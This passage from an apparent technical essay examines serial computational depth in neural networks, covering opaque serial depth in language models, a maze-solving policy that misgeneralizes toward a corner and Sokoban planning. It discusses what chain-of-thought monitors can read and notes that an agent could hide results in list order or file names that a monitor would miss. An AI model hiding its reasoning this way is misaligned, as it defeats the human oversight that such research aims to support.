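A policy that turns a Tetris piece until it fits needs only a shallow check at each step. How much depth it saves by acting depends on how depth is measured. The figure of 17 for the maze network is a count of layers, but the number of operations that depend on one another can vary from layer to layer.

### Circuit depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a measure of depth from complexity theory that does not depend on what counts as a layer. They describe a network as a circuit of gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Depth is again the length of the longest path through the circuit.

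Many circuits can compute the same function as a network, so the network's depth is defined as that of the shallowest such circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a circuit could store the right answer for every possible input in a table, and depth would no longer reflect how much serial reasoning the task takes.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the network's operations. Adding n numbers, two at a time, takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

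| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9, for a network that most people would say has three layers.

Counted the same way, the maze network has a depth of a little over 200. Most of its convolutions run over 128 channels, so each output is the sum of 9 × 128 = 1,152 products. Adding them takes 11 levels, and the multiplication and the ReLU bring the layer to 13. But the network may not be able to follow a route of 200 squares, because most of these levels only add up products within a layer. Information still moves sideways through the image about once per layer.

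Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit, such as one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, can solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for this result, and they expect a network of limited depth to struggle with much planning in a single pass.

Mazes are easier than the general problem because nothing in them happens by chance. In each of the nine rounds of joining segments, a circuit adds two distances for every possible midpoint and takes the smallest of the 337 sums, which takes 10 levels. About 90 levels are therefore enough, fewer than the maze network has. But the network's small local filters are badly suited to combining every pair of squares with every midpoint. The depth limit in this maze therefore concerns what this kind of network can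 learn to do in one pass, since no theorem rules out computing the shortest route at this depth.

### Depth that people cannot read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure for language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading all the earlier tokens before producing the next. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, but not the computation between tokens.

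Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through any point people can interpret. A language model's whole computation is one large circuit that contains a copy of the model for every token, like the mouse's unrolled episode. If tokens count as interpretable, an ordinary language model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, however much text it writes.

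For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 levels for the smallest version, with about 1 billion weights, 6,206 and 8,754 for the next two, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Their published automatic calculator gives figures about 28 percent higher because it doesn't make some simplifications. The length of the text has little effect, and doubling it adds 8 levels in the smallest model.

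The bound depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing the draft and a set of vectors from each round to the next. The bound is 608,016 if nobody can interpret what passes between rounds, but 23,571 if people can, which is close to the 21,235 of the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on. Engels and colleagues found they could reduce each vector to its eight most probable tokens without making the model perform worse, which supports the lower figure.

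*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) replaces this judgement with a narrower rule. A point in the computation counts as interpretable only if training has taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. In addition, nobody may have added outputs without such a meaning, or changed the model so that it reads the outputs as some other kind of data. Developers can calculate the resulting measure, called NLS depth, before they train a model. DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth because its vectors are not text.

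For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues' bound is 1,954, less than half the earlier one. The model has 22 blocks of depth 73 and 4 of depth 79, and reading out the next token adds 32. Both teams count the same tokens as interpretable here, but Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several.

A long path can involve little reasoning. In the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, normalisation steps that work on only 16 numbers at a time add about 12,200 levels. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, since so few numbers cannot support dangerous hidden reasoning. The same problem arises in the maze. An episode's longest chain can run through thousands of layers, but between passes it goes through only the mouse's position, which holds at most 8.4 bits.

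If the mouse's positions count as interpretable, an episode of 200 steps has the opaque depth of one pass, though its serial depth can be 200 times as great. Anyone can read a position, but it may not pass one test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, which is whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from that point alone. People can tell from a position where the mouse has gone, but not why.

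### A fork with a deep dead end

Suppose a network recognises a dead end only if the end is at most r squares away, and otherwise treats the corridor as a possible way through. In the maze below, r is 5, and a dead end of L = 8 squares begins at the junction J.

```
start . . J 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 #
          |
          way to the cheese
```

At J the end is eight squares away, so the network cannot distinguish the two branches. Suppose the mouse wrongly goes right. On square 3 the end is five squares away, so the network detects it and turns the mouse round. On square 2 the end is six squares away, too far for the network to detect. The mouse is in the same state as on its way in, so it makes the same move, back to square 3. It goes back and forth between these two squares until the episode ends. In general, it oscillates between the squares L − r − 1 and L − r steps into the dead end.

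The network reached the correct conclusion on square 3, but one step later it has no trace of it. Three changes would fix this.

One option is to let the mouse leave a lasting mark on a square as it leaves, and have the network treat marked squares as walls. On square 3 the mouse recognises the dead end, marks the square and steps back. On square 2 the next square is now closed, so it marks square 2 and steps back again. When it gets back to J, the right-hand branch looks like a wall, so it takes the other branch. The mistake adds six moves, three in and three out, or 2(L − r) in general. The marks need one bit per square, and the network needs no more depth than before.

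Internal memory also works. If the network remembers the direction of its last move, it can tell whether it is on square 2 going in or coming out. On the way out, it can keep walking until it reaches the junction and choose the next branch there. Two bits are enough to store one of four directions.

The remaining repair is to add more layers. If the network fills in dead ends at one square per layer, three more layers raise r from 5 to 8, and the mouse never enters the corridor. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated movement and object-handling tasks. Most earlier work used 2 to 5 layers. The deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better and behaved in qualitatively different ways. This shows that depth can help a policy reach goals, but not that it helps by letting the policy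 see further along a route.

Training does teach memoryless networks to avoid such oscillations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compared a recurrent and a feedforward network on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The recurrent network sometimes walked in a circle, but the feedforward network almost never did. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that any cycle would trap the feedforward network, since it has no memory.

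### When acting makes up for a shallow network

Acting helped in the fork once the environment recorded the mouse's mistake and the mouse could undo it. A shallow policy can also succeed without making a mistake, if each action leaves an intermediate result for the next pass to use.

Mao and colleagues use the Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which a hand stacks and unstacks blocks on a table. Suppose the goal is to clear block B, which lies under a tower. The hand can't remove the block on B until it has removed the block on top of that one, and so on up the tower. A planner that works backwards from the goal needs one reasoning step for each block in the tower.

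A policy that acts can skip this reasoning. When the hand is empty and B is not clear, the policy picks up any block that has nothing on top and stands on another block. When the hand holds a block, the policy puts it on the table. Neither rule requires tracing a tower, so a fixed number of layers can compute both for any number of blocks. Each pair of moves reduces the number of blocks standing on other blocks by one, and the arrangement of the blocks records this progress.

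The policy makes up for its shallowness with extra moves. If there are three towers of five blocks and B is at the bottom of one, clearing B takes only four removals. The shallow policy may dismantle the other two towers first and need twelve. This would be a poor policy if each removal took a lot of time or energy, or if the other towers had to stay up. If only reaching the goal matters, the extra moves are acceptable and the depth limit no longer constrains the policy.

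Mao and colleagues prove a more general version of this for planning problems in which an agent can achieve an action's conditions one after another while protecting only a few of them at a time. A problem's width is the number of conditions that a backward search has to keep intact. In the Blocks World, the width stays constant however many blocks there are. Constant width limits the size of each layer in their construction, but the number of layers may still grow with the problem. For the depth to be fixed too, the policy must be able to pick the right rule directly from the current state, and people or training usually have to find a way to do that.

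### When a wrong move cannot be undone

Now suppose a door closes behind the mouse as soon as it leaves J. The network must then choose a branch for good before it can recognise the dead end. If both branches look alike within r squares, it does no better than chance. The episode may last hundreds of steps, but the layers that run after the choice cannot improve that choice. It can depend only on the pass at J and on what earlier passes left in the environment, which here is just the mouse's position.

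In general, acting does not relax the limit when a choice comes early, cannot be undone and depends on facts too far away for one pass to take into account. This would change if the policy had somewhere to write before choosing. If the mouse could leave crumbs on an open floor in front of the fork, it could copy the maze there, mark the dead ends in the copy one square at a time, and read the answer before going through the door. A shallow policy could do all of this over many steps.

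In the puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. Mao and colleagues say that no feedforward policy of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general.

Results differ on small levels. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on 10×10 levels with four boxes. After a billion training steps, two feedforward networks solved 92 and 96 percent of unseen levels. The best recurrent network, which repeats its layers three times before each move, solved 99 percent.

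They then built a harder set by keeping only levels that a small recurrent network, with its memory reset at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. Recurrent networks that kept their memory and were trained on levels of this difficulty solved 91.5 and 94 percent of them. This comparison somewhat favors memory, because the levels were chosen for the mistakes of one small memoryless network, and a larger one might not make the same mistakes.

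### Answers stored in the weights

A memoryless network can solve 96 percent of the ordinary levels partly because its weights hold the results of training, a long serial computation in which each update builds on the previous one. The trained network can therefore recognise situations whose consequences it could not work out in a single pass. For example, a box in a corner can never leave it. Working this out means considering every possible push, but a network that has lost many levels this way only has to detect the corner.

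Taufeeque and colleagues may have seen this happen during training. Within the first 70 million training steps, their recurrent network began to benefit from extra time to compute before its first move. This benefit kept growing on the hardest levels but later shrank on medium-difficulty levels. They suggest that the network may have learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels and so needed less computation during play.

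Stored answers cover only situations that resemble the training examples. The maze network was trained on 100,000 mazes, a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so it cannot look up whole mazes and must rely on patterns that recur in many of them, such as short dead ends.

The remaining decisions also often get easier as the agent approaches the target. Suppose a route of 100 squares has a fork every ten squares, and the network can judge corridors up to 17 squares ahead. At the last fork, ten squares from the cheese, it can trace the correct branch to the cheese, so it does not need to know how deep the wrong one is. At each of the eight earlier forks, it has to recognise the dead end instead, which it can do only if the dead end is at most 17 squares deep. Its mistakes will therefore mostly happen early. The agent still has time to correct early mistakes in a maze, but in Sokoban an early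 wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

### Extra iterations inside the network

Recurrent networks can gain serial depth without using the environment, by applying the same layers repeatedly to their own internal state. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks to mark the solution of mazes on 9×9 grids and tested them on 13×13 grids. At a depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 29.7 percent of the larger mazes and feedforward networks solved 22.5 percent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half, and they solved more than 70 percent when run for five more iterations without further training.

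A feedforward network cannot gain depth by repeating its layers, because each layer has learned a different function. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) took repetition much further, with a network that was trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 iterations and solved a far larger maze with 10,000 iterations, the equivalent of 100,004 convolutional layers.

These iterations compute something close to dead-end filling. All dead ends shrink at the same time, so the number of rounds depends on the deepest one, not on the size of the maze. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reran a trained network of this kind and recorded when its answer for each pixel stopped changing. This took an average of 6.2 iterations on 9×9 mazes and 19.7 on 33×33 mazes, roughly in proportion to the mazes' side length. The test covered one network and 32 mazes of each size.

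*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, by Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, reports that the output of such a network matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every one of the paper's ordinary test mazes, which were as large as 99×99 squares.

The network failed in two kinds of maze that it had not met in training. In mazes with loops, it left the loops in its answer, as dead-end filling does, because no square on a loop ever becomes a dead end. Running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. When the start had more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the network had learned only an approximation of it. Extra iterations can extend a learned procedure, but they don't correct it.

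In Sokoban, a recurrent network can gain iterations by taking actions that leave the puzzle unchanged. When Guez and colleagues made their trained network spend up to ten steps on such actions before playing, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test and found a gain of 4.7 percent with six waiting moves and slightly less with sixteen. Their network runs through nine layers in sequence for each move, so six waiting moves give it 54 more layers before it has to push a box.

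The network also learned to take extra time on its own. In the medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 cycles in which the player walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Most cycles began in the first five steps, when a wrong push does the most damage. Forcing the network to wait for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting moves, the network then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The walking apparently served mainly to pass time while the network computed.

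*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines what the network computes in that time. Some channels of its internal state hold, for each square, the direction in which it will push a box from there. The network starts these paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them a few squares in each iteration. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last part, so that another path can form. Wiping what 59 of these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping 37 channels with other functions reduced it by 10.5 percent. The path channels record which paths have failed and keep that record from one step to the next, as marks on the floor would for the mouse in the fork.

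Waiting gains a memoryless policy nothing, because the next observation is the same and so are the probabilities that the network computes from it.

### Writing tokens and rereading them

A language model that reasons in text is more like the mouse with crumbs than the recurrent network. The standard design, the transformer, has a fixed number of layers per token. It reuses activations from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers before it produced. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a token that the model writes and then rereads. The smallest Gemma 3 model can carry out a chain of up to 1,954 operations per token, so after 1,000 tokens the chain can be almost 2 million operations long. The longest stretch between readable points is still 1,954 operations.

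Text can store much more than the maze can. Gemma 3 chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token can carry up to 18 bits, while a move of the mouse carries at most 2.3. More importantly, tokens accumulate. When the mouse moves from square 3 to square 2, its new position replaces the old one, and the conclusion it reached on square 3 is lost. If a model writes "the right-hand branch is a dead end", that sentence stays in its input for every later token, until the text outgrows its limit or someone cuts it. Wrong conclusions stay too. The model cannot delete a token, so it has to write a correction afterward and give the correction more weight than the error.

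Written reasoning also removes much of the difficulty with early, irreversible choices. The model can write hundreds of tokens about a fork before it takes a step, without changing anything in the maze. This gives it the same room to compute before committing that open floor in front of a door would.

Some newer designs put the extra depth inside the model instead. A looped transformer repeats its layers several times before each token, which multiplies its depth by the number of repeats. Other designs feed the internal state back into the first layer without turning it into text, so the opaque depth grows with every step of reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that 1,000 such steps give 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. They report that no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company's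 current models, including GPT-6 Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4.

### Agents that keep notes in files

When a language-model agent saves notes in files, the notes relax the depth limit just as marks do for the mouse. A later session can start from the conclusions of an earlier one without working them out again.

Sheffield and colleagues do not count notes in ordinary text, written summaries that replace an overlong text, or text messages between agents toward opaque depth, because every path from one pass to another still goes through tokens that people can read. If an agent stored its activations and loaded them later, the longest chain of such memories would determine the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if a model can read such a memory, process it and write it back, the model's size does not limit the opaque depth.

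Sheffield and colleagues treat the computer that an agent uses through its tools as outside the AI system. If an agent writes a short program that searches a large maze, the computer may carry out billions of operations in sequence without adding to the agent's NLS depth. A monitor can read the program and its output, but a low depth for the model does not indicate how long a computation the agent and its computer can perform together.

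Readable notes may still explain little. Sheffield and colleagues count text as an interpretable point even if later training makes it hard to understand, because they want a measure that developers can apply before training. An agent could also record a result in the order of a list or the name of a file, much as the corridor agent recorded which way to turn by walking along one wall. The commands would be in plain text, but a monitor would need to know the encoding to see that they stored anything.

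## The maze-solving network over a whole episode

The maze network has no memory, and only the mouse's position changes during an episode, so the network's behaviour in a given maze can be written as a fixed list of the probabilities of the five moves at every open square. A researcher can use that list to work out where the mouse will go from any square.

### An arrow on every square

Mini and colleagues produce the list by placing the mouse on each open square and running the network once per square, which takes 337 passes for the largest maze. Several of the network's 15 outputs have the same effect, so they add up the probabilities of those outputs. By their count, three outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* counts eleven that do nothing.

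They then draw one arrow per square. Its horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Suppose a pass gives 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for standing still. The arrow's parts are then 0.6 and −0.04, so it points almost directly right. Together, the arrows form a vector field.

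An arrow leaves out some information. A mouse that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each gets an arrow of length zero, and so does a mouse that never moves. Predicting routes exactly requires the probabilities themselves.

### From arrows to routes

These probabilities define a Markov chain whose states are the open squares. The mouse moves at random from square to square, with probabilities that depend only on its current square, and it never leaves the cheese square because the episode ends there. A reader of the first write-up by Mini and colleagues suggested multiplying the table of probabilities by itself to see where the mouse ends up. Each squaring doubles the number of steps the table covers, so nine squarings give the mouse's likely position after 512 steps, just over the limit of 500.

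A made-up corridor shows why a single step is not enough to predict the outcome:

```
square   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
arrow    →   →   ←   ←   →   →   cheese
```

The arrow on square 1 points straight at the cheese, but a mouse that starts there and always follows the arrows never reaches it. The mouse gets to square 3, turns back, and then alternates between squares 2 and 3. This pair of squares is a trap. The trap and the cheese are both end points of the field, and the basin of an end point is the set of squares from which the arrows lead to it. Squares 1 to 4 are in the basin of the trap, and squares 5 and 6 are in the basin of the cheese.

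In a maze without loops, every trap comes with a boundary between basins, like the one between squares 4 and 5. A maze with n squares has n − 1 connections. If the arrow on each of the n − 1 squares without cheese points to an open neighbour, there are as many arrows as connections, so whenever two arrows share a connection, some other connection has none. Two arrows on one connection point at each other and form a trap, while a connection without arrows separates two basins. The number of traps therefore equals the number of boundaries, and if there are no traps, the arrows lead to the cheese from every square.

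The real mouse samples its moves, so it can cross a boundary against the arrows. Suppose it follows each arrow in the corridor with probability 0.9 and otherwise tries to go the opposite way. From square 1, it needs about 250 moves on average to reach the cheese, compared with about 7 if all six arrows pointed right. If the arrow on square 5 also pointed left, the average would be about 2,200 moves, and most episodes would end before the mouse reached the cheese.

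### Where the mouse settles

In many of the fields that Mini and colleagues drew, the arrows near the cheese lead to it and most of the others lead up and to the right. The area from which the arrows lead to the cheese can be very small. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner from a square only three squares north of the cheese. In another, the arrows lead to the top centre of the maze from everywhere except right beside the cheese. The researchers chose these mazes because they were interesting, and they warn that the selection is not representative and that the network often does reach the cheese.

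Some fields have an end point that is neither the cheese nor the corner. In the researchers' most common example maze, the arrows converge in a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the 5×5 corner region. The researchers had expected only tendencies towards the cheese and the corner, and at first they dismissed such mazes as exceptions, but they later found the same thing in several others. During training, every image showed the cheese inside that region, so rewards never directly shaped the arrows for images with the cheese elsewhere.

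### Predicting the outcome of an episode

A vector field describes one maze. To find out what makes the mouse choose the cheese across many mazes, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted it to 8,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate, and tested it on 2,000 others. Given four distances, the regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3 percent of the test mazes. The mouse reached it in 69.1 percent of mazes, so always predicting success would be right that often.

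The researchers repeated the analysis on 5,239 mazes, this time keeping only distances whose effect did not change direction when other distances were added to or removed from the regression. The table gives the weights from both regressions. A negative weight means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the distance is longer.

| Distance | First regression | Later regression |
|---|---|---|
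| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | +1.326 | left out |
| Correct predictions | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Correct if always predicting "cheese" | 69.1% | 71.4% |

Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduces the later regression's accuracy the most, to 75.9 percent. Leaving out either of the other two distances reduces it by less than one percentage point. Those two are closely correlated (0.886), so each can largely replace the other. In a second batch of 10,000 episodes, leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The researchers are confident that path distance influences the mouse, but much less sure that straight-line distance does.

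Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance. The researchers ran one episode per maze, and the mouse samples its moves, so even a perfect model of the policy would sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

A long path to the cheese can also lower the success rate by making the mouse less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square and by giving it more chances to go wrong afterwards. To separate these effects, the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances. They then looked only at the probabilities on the decision square, where the move towards the cheese became far less likely. So the choice itself depends on the walls between the mouse and the cheese.

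*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found regular patterns in whole episodes for a larger set of agents. Brown and Young trained 108 agents with convolutional networks to reach objects of a given colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

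For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require agents to be this consistent. Agents usually preferred objects with the training target's shape to objects with its colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. These scores ignore where the objects are, however, and in the cheese mazes the location of the cheese was the best predictor.

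*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recreates the cheese-in-the-corner task to study training methods that make such errors less common. Its mazes have a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, which can create loops or cut the mouse off from the cheese. In a maze with loops, the mouse can be trapped by arrows that lead it around a block forever, as well as by two arrows that point at each other.

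### Moving the target inside the network

Mini and colleagues changed numbers inside the network and watched the routes change to find where it holds its target during a pass, which the regressions do not show. About halfway through a pass, the network holds 128 grids of 16×16 numbers. One grid, channel 55, has positive values of around 0.6 where the cheese is. The researchers set a single number in this grid to +5.5 in every pass and let the rest of the pass run as usual. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

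To measure success, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the direct route to each target square. If the route takes t moves and the network gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_t, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along a route, so long routes do not score lower just because they are long. On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 with channel 55 edited alone and 0.695 with all eleven cheese-tracking channels edited. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also have other ways of using the cheese's position.

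These scores do not measure the share of episodes in which the mouse arrives. A ten-square route with a 0.6 probability of stepping forward at each square scores 0.60, and so does a route with a probability of 0.95 at nine squares and 0.01 at the tenth. If the mouse steps back whenever it does not step forward, it takes about 40 moves on average to finish the first route and more than 200 to finish the second.

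Retargeting fails mostly for targets where the mouse would not normally go. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on the route from the start to the top-right corner, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route, and about 0.2 for those farthest away. The edits raised scores at every distance, by a factor of up to about five near the route, but the mouse still usually went elsewhere when the target was far from the route. Average scores in the paper also fell as mazes grew, although Turner, in a separate post on the same network, had the impression that small mazes were harder to retarget.

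A value of +5.5 is about nine times what channel 55 normally produces, so the network might respond to it unusually. Mini and colleagues therefore also replaced the eleven channels with values from a forward pass on another maze. The most probable move on the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, with a little other information.

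Across all squares of 30 mazes, the same replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of only 1.26 percent when the cheese was elsewhere and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. A small effect is partly expected, because in a maze without loops, moving a target from A to B changes the correct move only on the path between them. From every other square, both lie in the same direction. But even a path of 20 squares covers 6 percent of the largest maze, so a complete change of target should have a larger effect. These eleven channels seem to steer the mouse in only part of the maze, which fits the small basins around the cheese.

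### Erasing the cheese and strengthening the corner

The researchers also changed all 32,768 numbers at this point in the network at once. They ran one pass with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in the maze, and another without the cheese. The difference between the two sets of numbers is the "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector in every later pass, wherever the mouse was. In 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Using random numbers of a similar size in place of the cheese vector made its movements incoherent.

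On the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the numbers the network would produce without cheese. It also works elsewhere because information spreads slowly through the early layers. By this layer, a pixel in the middle of the image can affect only a 10×10 patch of each 16×16 grid, or about eight maze squares in each direction. If the mouse is more than about 16 squares from the cheese along a row or column, both at the start and now, the cheese contributes the same numbers in both passes, so subtracting the vector removes its effect completely. At shorter distances the subtraction is only approximate, and in some mazes the mouse behaved differently from one that saw no cheese.

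Other results also suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese in one particular place. This worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector had almost no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese. Turner found that the method also worked on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with different corner regions, except for one that never detoured to get cheese. The method's effect on the network trained with a 2×2 region was less clear.

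The network has no memory, so the experimenters had to repeat the edit in every pass. An edit to a single pass can affect later passes only by changing where the mouse goes. If the mouse stays in the same basin, the unedited network will tend to lead it back to the original route. If the edit pushes the mouse into another basin, the network will tend to take it to a different end point, whereas an agent that stored a destination and kept to it would still head for its original destination.

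Turner built a second vector to strengthen the pull towards the corner. He edited a maze so that a corridor led all the way to the top-right square, and took the difference between the network's activations for this maze and the original. In the maze where the mouse had settled in a dead end on the right, adding this vector on every pass sent it to the top-right corner. The arrows changed mostly in the upper right part of the maze, but this was enough to change where routes from far away ended. At half strength the effect was minor, and at 20 times the normal strength the mouse mostly moved down or left wherever it was. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

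*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 post on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer each amount to a push in one direction, such as "go up". These pushes lead to the cheese when it is in the corner region, but often lead to the corner when it is elsewhere. At each step, the network adds up the pushes, and the mouse is most likely to move in the direction with the strongest total.

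Together, the experiments suggest that at each step the network finds the cheese in the image again, combines the cheese's position with a pull towards the top right and other influences, and outputs a direction to move from the current square. The mouse's route comes from repeating this calculation at every step. None of the experiments found a stored route inside the network, but they did not look for one systematically, so the network may still trace part of the route within a single forward pass.

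### How far ahead one pass looks

The hand-edited mazes show that the network takes some account of walls that are not next to the mouse, but not how many squares of the route it can follow. The limit of about eight squares applies only halfway through the network, and later layers can combine information from the whole image. A direct test would change a maze at increasing distances along the route and record when the changes no longer affect the arrow on the decision square.

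Researchers have looked for planned moves in other networks using probes, which are simple models trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes found the best upcoming moves in the chess network Leela Chess Zero up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player). *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes preliminary tests on a recurrent agent in a game with pills and ghosts. Probes could read from the agent's internal state which squares it was about to visit. The planned path seemed to run to a target, such as a pill, rather than for a fixed number of steps. This agent keeps its state between steps, so the result is weak evidence about a network that starts afresh on every square.

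The maze network may be easier to examine if it is built with bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of weighted sums. Researchers can analyse the weights of these layers more directly than those of ordinary ones. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes such a variant. It did as well as a simplified version of the ordinary network on Maze and sometimes better on other Procgen games, but the experimenters used the games' easy settings.

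It is also unclear how much the mouse relies on chance. In some episodes it may reach the cheese only because an unlikely move took it out of a trap, and the published success rates count these together with episodes in which it followed the arrows. The list of probabilities would be enough to tell them apart. For each maze, one could check whether the mouse arrives when it always takes the most probable move, and compare that with its chance of arriving within 500 sampled moves. If it arrives only when it samples, random moves are getting it past mistakes that the network would otherwise repeat.

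## Whether an episode of local steps counts as search toward a goal

One can describe the maze network's route as a search for a target or as a chain of reactions that happens to end somewhere. Which description is right depends partly on facts about the network and partly on the definitions of search and optimization, which vary among researchers.

### Search inside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function, a scoring rule that the system represents explicitly.

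By this definition, only a system's internal workings count. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training searches through many settings of an image classifier's weights, but the finished classifier generally runs no search. TreeQN is a clear example of an agent that does search, because its designers built it to simulate moves inside its own representation of the environment and use the outcomes when it values an action.

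The maze network is harder to classify. It scores each of its 15 actions, so one could call the actions candidates and the scores an objective. But the scores only set the probability of each move, and no experiment has shown that the network computes them by working out where each move would lead. Hubinger and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because networks are difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

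Their paper also asks whether training or the trained network does the work of finding a good policy. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. A route with ten two-way forks is one of 1,024, so picking it out takes ten bits. Suppose an environment has N variants that each need a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits in total. Of these, f(x) go into producing a network that can itself apply x bits in whichever variant it meets. The rest of the training effort spreads over all the variants, so each variant receives

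(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. One more bit of work by the network adds 1 to the second term and takes f′(x)/N from the first. It therefore pays as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. If the cost is 5,000 bits, searching inside the network pays with 100,000 different mazes but not with 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and real mazes depart from it. Short dead ends look similar in every maze, so a rule learned in one maze also helps in others. The formula also has no term for what an agent finds out by acting. A mouse that backs out of a dead end has ruled out a branch by moving, rather than through training or a search inside the network.

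### Selection and control

The definition leaves out much of what people call optimization, as Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process makes a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only the final result matters. Neural network training and natural selection both work this way. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts, because it cannot try several routes and keep the best one.

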